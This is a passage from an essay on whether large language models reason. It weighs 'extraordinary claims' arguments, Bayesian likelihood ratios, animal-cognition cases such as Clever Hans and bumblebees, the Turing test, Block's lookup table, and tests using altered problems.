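In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), David Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so others could apply it to anything that violates majority opinion. Deming thinks they use the maxim to suppress new ideas. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Two critics dismissed it as an extraordinary claim, although Deming thinks it had significant evidence behind it. Scientists still dispute the hypothesis, so the critics may have been right about the impact. Sagan did not use the maxim to stop research, and even thought that work on reincarnation deserved "further inquiry".

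Deming proposes a strict definition, which he attributes to Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations contradict it exactly. It is extraordinary to claim that a dropped stone will hang in the air, but falling stones never made it extraordinary to claim that people could build a flying machine, because "a stone is not an airplane". By this definition, the claim that machines reason is not extraordinary either, because observing that calculators and thermostats do not reason is not the same as observing that LLMs do not.

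The definition is too narrow, and Hume did not hold it. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost. The prince had never been anywhere cold, so nothing he had seen contradicted the reports. Hume nevertheless calls freezing "extraordinary" from the prince's point of view, though not miraculous, and says the prince was right to want "pretty strong testimony". Deming also writes that earlier failures stop counting against an experiment if even one parameter has changed. By that rule, the failure of a perpetual-motion machine would not count against a second machine that differed only in colour.

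Reasoning by an LLM is more like frost to someone from the tropics, which is unfamiliar, than like a floating stone, which contradicts experience. Someone who had used only calculators and the chatbots of the 1990s had never seen an LLM fail to reason, but had also seen very little that resembled an LLM reasoning. Such a person could reasonably ask for strong evidence without treating the claim as a miracle.

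Truzzi, in *On the Extraordinary* (1978), offers a more useful measure than Deming's. He separates what surprises people from what conflicts with scientific theory, and says that scientists should go by the second. Deming's objection that Truzzi merely swaps "extraordinary" for the equally subjective "unexpected" leaves out this distinction. Bigfoot seems stranger to most people than telepathy does, but finding Bigfoot would only add an ape to zoology, while establishing telepathy would force psychologists to rethink their subject. *Carl Sagan was wrong*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, has an example of a claim that is surprising but doesn't conflict with theory: every minute, you are bound to inhale some molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This follows from the size of the atmosphere and the chemistry of nitrogen, so it needs no extraordinary new evidence.

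By Truzzi's measure, how extraordinary machine reasoning is depends on which theories it would contradict. It would contradict nothing in physics or computer science, but it would seriously challenge Floridi's view that statistical processing of text cannot amount to intelligence. It would also challenge the view that reasoning requires a built-in logical rule and that networks have none. Both views are disputed, so they can't justify a very low prior unless their proponents first establish them.

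Truzzi also separates extraordinary events from extraordinary explanations, and for LLMs the event has become ordinary. Anyone can watch a model answer the flag puzzle correctly, but people disagree about the explanation. Truzzi's advice is to try ordinary explanations first and, if they all fail, to weigh the extraordinary ones against each other. So if Ben rules out memorisation, he still hasn't shown that the model worked back along the two conditionals, because it might have used a mixture of shortcuts. But Truzzi also objects to critics of parapsychology who presume fraud without evidence, since nobody could ever refute them. The same objection applies to people who attribute every success of an LLM to contamination (test problems in its training data) without checking for it.

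### The maxim as arithmetic

Laplace's essay also contains, in words, the rule that is now called Bayes's rule. It says how far evidence should move someone from a starting probability. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and the posterior odds are the odds of the claim after taking the evidence into account.

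Suppose Cara wants to be 95% confident that a model reasons, which means odds of 19:1. If her prior odds are 1:1000, she needs a likelihood ratio of 19,000, because 19,000 × 1/1000 = 19. If her prior odds are 1:4, a probability of 20%, she needs a ratio of 76. An extraordinary claim is then one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. Deming is right that science does not have two types of evidence, but he is wrong to think that extraordinary evidence has to be numerous, because one test that a non-reasoner would almost never pass can be stronger evidence than a thousand easy ones.

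A few more puzzles may be enough to close the gap between 76 and 19,000. If the only alternative to reasoning is guessing, and Cara uses yes-or-no puzzles that a reasoner always gets right, each correct answer doubles the odds, because a guesser is right half the time. Seven correct answers in a row give a ratio of 128, which is enough for the higher prior. Fifteen give 32,768, which is enough for the lower one, so the extraordinary claim would need only eight more puzzles to be well supported.

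Real sceptics think that LLMs have seen similar puzzles before, not that they guess. If so, a fifteenth solved puzzle may add almost no evidence to the fourteenth. Suppose that Ann gives a model three tests and it passes them all. A reasoner would certainly pass each test, and a non-reasoner would pass any one of them with a probability of 1/10, so each pass on its own has a likelihood ratio of 10. Ann multiplies the three ratios and gets 1000. With prior odds of 1:4 that the model reasons, her posterior odds are 250:1, a probability of 99.6%.

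Ann's multiplication is correct only if a non-reasoner that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. Laplace multiplies simple probabilities only when events are independent. When they are dependent, he multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second *given* the first. Suppose all three tests come from the same textbook. A non-reasoner that passed the first probably had the textbook in its training data, so it might have a 1/2 chance of passing the second and then a 4/5 chance of passing the third. The combined ratio is 10 × 2 × 1.25 = 25, which raises Ann's probability to only about 86%. If passing one test guaranteed passing the others, the ratio would stay at 10 and her probability would be 71%.

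People who claim to have overwhelming evidence that neural networks reason need several tests, each of which a non-reasoner would fail for a different reason. A thousand versions of one puzzle that differ only in the names do not meet this requirement.

The same arithmetic can reveal an unstated prior. If Ben agrees that the evidence has a ratio of 10,000 in favour of reasoning and still thinks that the model probably doesn't reason, his prior odds must have been below 1:10,000, and he should be able to explain why they were so low. To be 95% confident that the model doesn't reason, he would need evidence with a ratio of 4.75 in his favour if he started at 1:4, but none if he started at 1:1000, because he would already be 99.9% confident.

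### Where the prior could come from

For most of the history of computing, machines that conversed in English could not reliably follow an argument. But machines have drawn inferences since at least 1956, when Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's program Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Its programmers wrote the logical rules into it, however, and nobody writes such rules into an LLM. Logic Theorist therefore shows that a machine can draw inferences, but it is little evidence of whether training on text produces one that does.

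The view that reasoning is a kind of computation also raises the prior. Thomas Hobbes held a version of it in the seventeenth century, and in 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any procedure a person can follow by rule. If reasoning is such a procedure, a reasoning machine breaks no law of nature. This makes it more probable that some possible network reasons, but it raises the probability much less for a particular model, because a network that could carry out the procedure may not be doing so.

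Past false alarms seem to support treating machine reasoning as an extraordinary claim. The best-known involved ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched for keywords, turned "my" into "your" and "I" into "you", and used stock phrases when it found no keyword. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family. Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

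ELIZA is good evidence that people attribute minds too easily. But it couldn't have solved the flag puzzle, and a simple test would have shown that. ELIZA mainly lowers the likelihood ratio of people's impressions, and has much less effect on the prior odds that a machine reasons. If people feel understood by nine in ten systems that understand them and by six in ten that don't, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A sceptic who has already discounted users' impressions for this reason should not also lower the prior because of ELIZA, since that would count the same fact twice.

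Recent forecasts of AI progress are a check on how good people's priors have been. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their error was small. Todd also underestimated progress. Many people accused his March 2025 article of repeating company leaders' hype, but the capabilities it projected for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

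Other reviews are more mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, whereas Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions in an earlier survey of 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones "just right" overall. Some people have expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario for rapid progress, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

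The record is a reason to distrust a very low prior on the claim that a model will soon solve some new kind of problem, though it doesn't justify believing every such claim.

### A different prior for each sense of "reasons"

Nearly all of these forecasts were about performance. A forecaster who underestimated the models' scores could still have been right about how the models solve problems. So the record should raise the prior for reasoning in the performance sense much more than in the process sense.

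A failed prediction is some evidence about process if it followed from a view of that process. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls thinking a year earlier that LLMs might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew the objection after they solved important open problems in mathematics, and now writes that forecasting agents can "reason through forecasting questions like a skilled human forecaster". Deniers who say that LLMs only recombine what they have read should likewise lose some confidence if that view led them to expect forecasting scores to level off. Those who never predicted a plateau have less reason to revise their view, but they can't claim that it has passed a test.

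The prior for the performance sense is now fairly high. For a current reasoning model and a new set of logic puzzles of a familiar kind, prior odds of 4:1 in favour would be reasonable, and a likelihood ratio of just under 5 would then be enough to make Cara 95% confident. That claim is not extraordinary, though it would have been in 2015.

A modest version of the process sense should have a lower prior, because a model can reach right answers by several routes and only some of them count as reasoning. Neither 1:4 nor even odds seems absurd, but odds of 1:1000 are hard to justify without an explanation of why training would so rarely produce reasoning. Stricter versions should have lower priors still. Any system that applies a built-in logical rule to sentence-like representations also takes inner steps that follow from one another, so the stricter claim cannot be more probable than the modest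 one. The claim that a model reasons exactly as humans do adds further conditions, which should lower its prior further.

The odds that LLMs reason are harder to estimate on accounts such as Boghossian's, which require a reasoner to take its premises to justify its conclusion. Much of the uncertainty is about what "taking" is, so two people might both give odds of 1:1000, one because of doubts about LLMs and the other because of doubts about the theory.

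### Horses, crows and bees

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether to be sceptical by default of claims that animals reason. Around 1904, a horse called Clever Hans became famous in Berlin for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not a fraud, and Hans could answer other people when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In some trials, two people each whispered a number to Hans without telling the other, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans nearly always answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always failed when the questioner didn't. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner.

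Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly when they finished asking and raised their heads slightly when Hans reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst later played the part of the horse and, with most people, could tell from such movements what number they had in mind. Truzzi mentions a similar case, the "mind-reading" horse Lady Wonder, as an extraordinary event with an ordinary explanation.

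Clever Hans is often cited in support of Morgan's Canon, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed in 1894. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan later added that the Canon doesn't rule out the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined whether anything justifies the Canon. Simplicity doesn't obviously justify it, because a single human-like faculty may be a simpler explanation than a dozen separate habits, and Morgan himself admitted that the human-like explanation was often the simplest. The Canon also stops people from seeing too much in an animal but makes it easier to see too little. Sober's remedy is empiricism, which he calls "the only prophylactic we need" in a passage that *Anthropocentric Bias in Language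 Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) quotes in its discussion of LLMs.

The odds formula supports Sober. If a lower and a higher faculty predict an animal's behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the behaviour should not change anyone's odds. The Canon's rule is to choose the lower faculty anyway, which makes sense only if lower explanations have usually turned out to be right. A lower faculty that *can* explain some behaviour may still predict it much less well than a higher one does.

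The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour in advance. He argues that if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" describes the related mistake of holding animals to an inflated picture of human thought, when people themselves rely heavily on rules of thumb and familiar patterns. Gilestro cites New Caledonian crows as an example of sceptics repeatedly changing the standard. The crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another, and critics attributed their successes to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to an adaptation for one narrow task. Scientists now widely accept that crows and their relatives reason about causes.

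The 2017 bumblebee experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues shows how to settle such a dispute without relying on a default. Bees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target to get sugar water. The trained bee always moved the furthest of three balls because the experimenters had glued the nearer ones down. When the observers were tested alone with all the balls free to move, they usually rolled the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the balls they had seen.

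If the bees had been copying what they saw, they should have rolled the furthest ball, so the result has a high likelihood ratio against simple copying. The ratio is lower against other hypotheses, such as that a bee has learned that balls belong on the target and pushes the first one it meets. Gilestro, who discloses that he studies insect cognition, reports that sceptics still attribute such findings to reflexes and simple rules. That is a fair hypothesis if they specify the rules and what else those rules predict.

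### From animals to machines trained on human text

Pfungst's method carries over well to LLMs. He found out where Hans's answers came from and predicted when Hans would fail, rather than dismissing him on the grounds that horses can't do arithmetic. Anyone who thinks that an LLM solves the flag puzzle from a memorised template can do the same, by changing whatever the template depends on and leaving the logic alone. But Hans got his cues during the test, whereas an LLM may have got the answer months earlier from its training data. The answer therefore has to be missing from the training data as well as unknown to the questioner, which is one reason unsolved problems are so interesting as tests.

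The lesson about two opposite mistakes also applies to LLMs. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily question whether an LLM's success shows real competence, but seldom question whether its failure shows a lack of competence. Psychologists who study animals have learned to ask both questions. For example, an animal that sees a mark on itself in a mirror but doesn't touch it may not recognise itself, or may not care about the mark.

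De Waal's argument from relatedness does not apply to LLMs. When a chimpanzee and a person do the same thing, supposing that they inherited the ability from a common ancestor is simpler than supposing that it evolved twice, but LLMs and people have no common ancestor. Morgan's scale of higher and lower faculties does not fit LLMs well either, because it is unclear why storing a large part of the internet should count as a lower ability than applying a two-line rule.

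Unlike animals, LLMs are also trained on millions of arguments written by people who were reasoning, so they could imitate reasoning without doing it. Some people conclude that human thought is the only proper standard for judging LLMs. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human thought is a good place to start looking, but that matching it in detail shouldn't be a condition of having an ability. For example, a model that adds by an unusual method can still add, provided that the method works for new numbers.

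None of this makes an LLM's prior lower than a bee's. Training on human text mainly lowers the likelihood ratio of each success, because a non-reasoner trained on so much text is more likely to succeed than one that wasn't. A sceptic could give bees and LLMs the same prior odds and still reasonably want more tests of the LLM. These tests are quick to run. Loukola and colleagues had to train their bees one at a time, while an experimenter can give the same model ten thousand new puzzles in an afternoon and wipe its memory of each one before the next.

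## Does behaving like a reasoner show that a system reasons?

Testing a model on ten thousand new puzzles produces only a record of its behaviour. Many people think that a good enough record shows that the model reasons. They rely on the duck test, a rule of thumb that anything that behaves like a duck is probably a duck.

### The duck test as an inference

In *These Strange New Minds*, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield writes that if something swims and quacks like a duck, "we should assume that it probably is a duck". Melanie Mitchell quoted the line in the *Times Literary Supplement* in May 2025. In a letter reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck*, a reader, Chris Zielinski, replied that a thing that quacks "could be anything at all" and compared chatbots to a doll that says "Mama" when tilted.

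Taken literally, the two statements are compatible, because Summerfield's is about what something that quacks probably is and Zielinski's is about what it might be. The doll also shows that observing more behaviour makes a better test. It says "Mama" whatever anyone says to it, so anyone who keeps talking to it soon realises it isn't a baby.

When Ann uses the duck test to claim that a model reasons in the performance sense, she only has to infer how it would do on puzzles she didn't try. A claim in the process sense requires more, because she is inferring a hidden cause from its effects and has to consider what else could have produced them.

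Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (2022), contrasts the duck test with "axiomatic rejection", the view that LLMs can't understand, whatever they do, because they lack something necessary for understanding. The contrast applies equally well to reasoning. Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. Someone who rejects machine reasoning on principle has to treat every test that an LLM passes as a bad test of reasoning, including tests that teachers and psychologists have used on people for decades. A duck tester has to say how many tests are enough and then accept the results. In 2022, GPT-3 was getting close to human scores on the False Belief Task, which psychologists use to test whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A strict duck tester would soon have had to conclude that GPT-3 had beliefs about other people's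 beliefs.

Trott leans towards the duck test, provided that researchers use many different kinds of test. He uses BERT, an early language model, as an example of what can go wrong with only one kind. BERT did well on a set of questions about which sentences follow from which by relying on telltale words in the questions. When researchers removed those words, it did no better than chance.

### The same standard for people and machines

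People already use the duck test on one another. They conclude that a colleague can follow an argument from how she behaves, without examining her neurons. Alan Turing built his 1950 "imitation game", now called the Turing test, around this fact. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing argued that if the interrogator can't, there are no grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. Harnad likewise holds in his pen-pal argument that anyone who judges the machine differently has to name a difference that matters.

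Turing meant the imitation game to be more demanding than idle chat. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing compared it to a viva voce, an oral examination that reveals whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, which a machine may fail even if it can handle friendly conversation.

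Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-way game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then picked the human. The researchers told some of the models to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. With that persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had found that judges accepted the best version of GPT-4 as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for humans.

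The 2025 result is impressive as imitation, but it is weak evidence of reasoning. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. The persona instructions doubled its score, and telling a model to use slang and leave out full stops can't have made it twice as good at inference. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, slightly fewer than ELIZA's 23%, even though GPT-4o could solve logic puzzles like the flag puzzle and ELIZA couldn't. Interrogators also rarely probed aggressively. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness *didn't* know something, so instantly solving a ten-link version of the flag puzzle might have revealed that a witness was a machine.

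Jones and Bergen reply to the charge that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that such tricks alone could not be enough, because each game compares a machine directly with a real person, and the machine has to seem more human than that person. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of humanlikeness, which is what they think it measures. They say it is not a direct test of intelligence.

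### Evidence that accumulates

A case for machine reasoning can rest on many pieces of evidence together. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current LLMs are generally intelligent. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they infer this from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, as people do when judging each other's intelligence: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

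Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it. AI proofs of open mathematical problems have since made it harder to say that no model is close to the third tier. Chen and colleagues also say that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, know every subject or work the way a human brain does.

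General intelligence is a broader claim than reasoning, and some tiers are more relevant to reasoning than others. GPT-4.5's 73%, which Johnson's article mentions, belongs to the first tier and adds little evidence of reasoning, for the reasons above. The expert tier adds much more, because Olympiad organisers set new problems each year, contestants have to prove their answers, and marks don't depend on how charming a contestant is.

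Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, even in pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors do not think this showed flexible reasoning. In a recent study, LLMs often gave news sources the same ratings as human judges but relied on different criteria. They also gave confident ratings where the evidence was limited and people withheld judgement.

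The news study is good evidence against the claim that LLMs judge *as humans do*, but a system could still reason by unusual criteria. Marcus and his co-authors go too far when they say that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into whether the processes behind it support abilities such as judgement and error correction. That would be true only if the behaviour's likelihood ratio were exactly 1. The pigeons' success with new pictures is also evidence, because it shows that they had learned something more general than a list of photographs.

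Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than Chen and colleagues and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations anyone can make at a keyboard, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when asked for the capital of France. They treat these observations as data that a theory of LLMs has to account for, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that ChatGPT understood nothing.

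Cappelen and Dever also criticise what they call "just an X" arguments, in which a sceptic observes that an LLM predicts text and concludes that it is *just* autocomplete. But Michael Jordan is a basketball player without being just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and still worth a hundred dollars. The sceptic can add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that LLMs understand them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. The sceptic could avoid this dilemma by describing the outputs neutrally, as strings of characters, and showing that a simple account of text prediction explains why the model produced them. But the sceptic would then have to give that explanation, and Cappelen and Dever are right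 that nobody has one.

Their own starting point has a similar problem. "ChatGPT understood the question" uses the word in dispute, and McDermott would presumably have asked them to report instead that G0034 was asked about France and typed "Paris". They could answer that people observe understanding all the time, for instance when a friend's reply shows that she got the joke. That is true of friends, but this answer relies on a record of human conversation, which is also the weakness of the default that Grzankowski and colleagues defend.

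Cappelen and Dever also call it a "performance–existence fallacy" to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks a mental capacity. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This example shows that failure doesn't prove a lack of capacity, but if success is evidence of a capacity, failure is evidence against it. Suppose a reasoner passes a hard test 60% of the time and a non-reasoner 1% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a system reasons by 60, and a failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. The failure is evidence against reasoning, though much weaker than the pass is evidence for it.

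### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Given the flag puzzle, it would find a conversation in which somebody asks about the flag and copy the answer, "No".

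In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. His example of the unintelligent system is a lookup table.

The table would be very large. If a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, which is a few minutes of talk, and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the number of possible sequences is

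$$50{,}000^{1000} = 5^{1000} \times 10^{4000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be $2^{1000}$ conversations, or about $10^{301}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

The table's size doesn't matter if the question is how to define intelligence or reasoning. A definition has to get every possible case right, so one imaginable machine that behaves perfectly without reasoning is enough to refute "to reason is to behave like a reasoner". The table does reason in the performance sense, and people who find that absurd have a good motive for preferring the process sense.

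An inference only has to be right in most actual cases. When Ann sees a model solve a new puzzle and infers that it reasoned, she compares how probable the explanations are, and the probability that the model contains $10^{301}$ conversations is zero. Block's table shows that her inference isn't a proof, which she may never have claimed it was, but it gives her no reason to lower her confidence.

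Some philosophers think the table doesn't even refute the definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. If so, the example gives even less support to those who deny that neural networks reason.

### What a model is too small to store

An actual LLM is tiny compared with Block's machine, and small even compared with its own training text. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the Meta model in the 2025 Turing test, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. If the weights stored nothing but training text, they could hold a little over 1% of it. Good compression might multiply that by ten, but most of the text still wouldn't fit.

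So an LLM can't be looking up its answers in a full copy of its training data. Millière and Buckner add that LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and have been shown to produce text that was not in the training data.

In some cases, a model's limited storage shows that it must have a method. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to pair two ten-digit numbers. If a model without a calculator reliably multiplied randomly chosen pairs, it would have to be working out the products somehow rather than recalling them, because a table of all the products would need more than a hundred million times as much space as LLaMA's weights.

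However, the method could be very shallow. The model could follow the rule "Answer 'No' if the last statement says that something is closed." This rule fits on one line and works for the café and for any invented word, but following it isn't reasoning. The argument from size therefore doesn't rule out Ben's suspicion that the model completed a familiar pattern, as long as the pattern is short. It also doesn't rule out that the model memorized the answers to famous puzzles, because a model has plenty of room for text that appears on thousands of websites.

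A more careful version of Ben's view is that LLMs interpolate. They do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail on problems that don't, which would require extrapolation. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One commenter who thinks that LLMs only interpolate added that this seldom matters, because most of what people do, including most science, is also interpolation. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to LLMs. Text can vary in so many ways that almost every new input lies outside the region the training examples cover, so by a strict geometrical standard LLMs extrapolate constantly. Ben can avoid this problem by specifying the kind of resemblance he means. Problems with invented words would test his view if he means shared wording, but if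 he means shared logical form, the test has to use a form that is unlikely to appear in the training examples.

### Decoys

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection to Chen and colleagues in the comments on Daily Nous. He accepts that people judge one another by behaviour, but says they also know that the behaviour came from a human being with a normal brain and no phone to cheat with. He considers this information relevant and denies that using it is a bias. In a grocery shop, he can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he learned that many people had spent a long time making convincing fake fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough.

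This is correct as a point about evidence, and ducks make it easy to put into numbers. Suppose that 95% of ducks quack when someone approaches, and that 1% of the other things on a pond do. Now suppose that hunters fill the pond with quacking decoys, so that 80% of the things that aren't ducks quack. The likelihood ratio of a quack before and after is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.01} = 95 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.2$$

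If one in five things on the pond is a duck, with or without decoys, the prior odds are 1:4. The same quack raises the probability of a duck from 20% to 96% without decoys, but only to 23% with them.

Maudlin's objection is compatible with Turing's demand for equal treatment, if equal treatment means applying the same rule to people and machines. The rule is to go by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the behavior is if the system reasons than if it doesn't. The ratio is high for a person with no phone and can be much lower for a system trained on human text and then on people's ratings of how good its answers seemed. This is a difference that matters, as Harnad required, but only because it affects the strength of the evidence. The same sentence from a machine that had never been exposed to human text would be as impressive as it is from a person. Similarly, Maudlin says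 he would be much readier to call a silicon alien intelligent, because it would presumably have evolved.

Maudlin then claims more than his argument supports. When another commenter asked whether any output could be good enough to persuade him by itself, he answered, "No, of course not", and cited the look-up table. But he also describes the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, in which people accept intelligence because it explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do. A table larger than the universe is a very poor alternative. If the remaining ones became bad enough, output together with ordinary knowledge of how LLMs work could be persuasive. He also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

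A shopper who worries that a piece of fruit is fake can also check it for seeds. Fake fruit looks right because its makers worked on its appearance, and they probably left out the seeds.

### What human text makes cheap to imitate

The decoy ratio of 1.2 applies only to quacking. Other behaviour by the same decoys might have a much higher ratio, so it matters which signs of reasoning a system picks up almost automatically by learning from human text.

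Fluent explanation is weak evidence that a system reasons. People who reason in writing say "therefore", set out their steps, consider objections and announce that they will check their work. A system that predicts such text will produce these things whether or not they have anything to do with how it found its answer. A confident description of how it solved the flag puzzle is weak evidence for the same reason, and so is the solution to any puzzle that is popular online. Each of these would be fairly good evidence if it came from something that had never been exposed to human writing.

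Reasoning is hard to imitate when a wrong answer can easily sound right and nobody has written down the right one. Suppose Cara invents twenty buildings and a set of interlocking conditionals about them, and asks which are open. All of the roughly one million possible answers sound equally good. A guesser would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. A system with a shortcut that was right 70% of the time for each building, independently of the others, would do so about once in 1,250. If a reasoner succeeds half the time, it is about 500,000 times as likely as the guesser to give a perfect answer, and about 630 times as likely as the system with the shortcut. Proofs of open problems and programs that have to run are hard to imitate for the same reason.

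Developers have made this harder to judge by training reasoning models on such problems. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that these models should no longer be described as text completers, because they are trained on large numbers of new problems and rewarded when their answers check out. A sceptic could see the result as a more elaborate imitation of reasoning, built to give right answers instead of plausible ones. That objection makes no difference to whether the models reason in the performance sense. Whether they reason in the process sense depends on whether training could produce something simpler than reasoning that earns the same rewards. The BERT example shows that it can when the problems share a feature that gives away the answer. The more the problems vary, the fewer shortcuts will work for all of them.

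Some human behaviour is hard to imitate because people leave it out of what they write. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter says on his blog that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges publish the legal grounds for their decisions but often not the political or moral considerations that moved them, so those considerations are missing from the opinions that models train on. Leiter counts this against the models' intelligence. A commenter objected that it shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, which seems right, since a clever law student makes the same mistake.

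Trott mentions a mechanical duck by the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, which quacked, moved its head and even produced something resembling droppings. Hearing it quack more would have told a suspicious visitor little about whether it digested food. The visitor could have tested that by feeding it dyed grain and checking the colour of the droppings, because a digesting duck's droppings depend on what it ate. Cara can run the same kind of test with her twenty buildings by changing one conditional and checking whether the model changes its answers for the buildings that depend on it and no others.

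## Do failures on altered problems show that a model does not reason?

Suppose Cara changes one conditional in her puzzle about twenty buildings, and a model that solved the original gets the new version wrong. People who deny that models reason base much of their case on failures like this. Some are good evidence about how models work, while others come from faults in the test.

### The robustness argument

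Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct the argument in three steps. Applied to reasoning, it goes:

- P1. If a model can reason, it should do well on every type of task for which reasoning is enough.
- P2. The model fails at some task of that type.
- C. We should be less confident that the model can reason, because reasoning is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other people's. The tutor may have been reusing questions, and the student may have memorised the answers.

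Failure on an altered problem only lowers confidence that a model reasons, and how much depends on how likely a reasoner was to fail. Suppose a reasoner would pass an altered problem 90% of the time and a system with a memorised template would pass 20% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.80, which divides the odds of reasoning by eight. If the alteration also makes the answer so long to write out that even a reasoner would pass only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88, and a failure should barely change the odds. Most critics of altered-problem tests try to show that a reasoner could easily have failed too.

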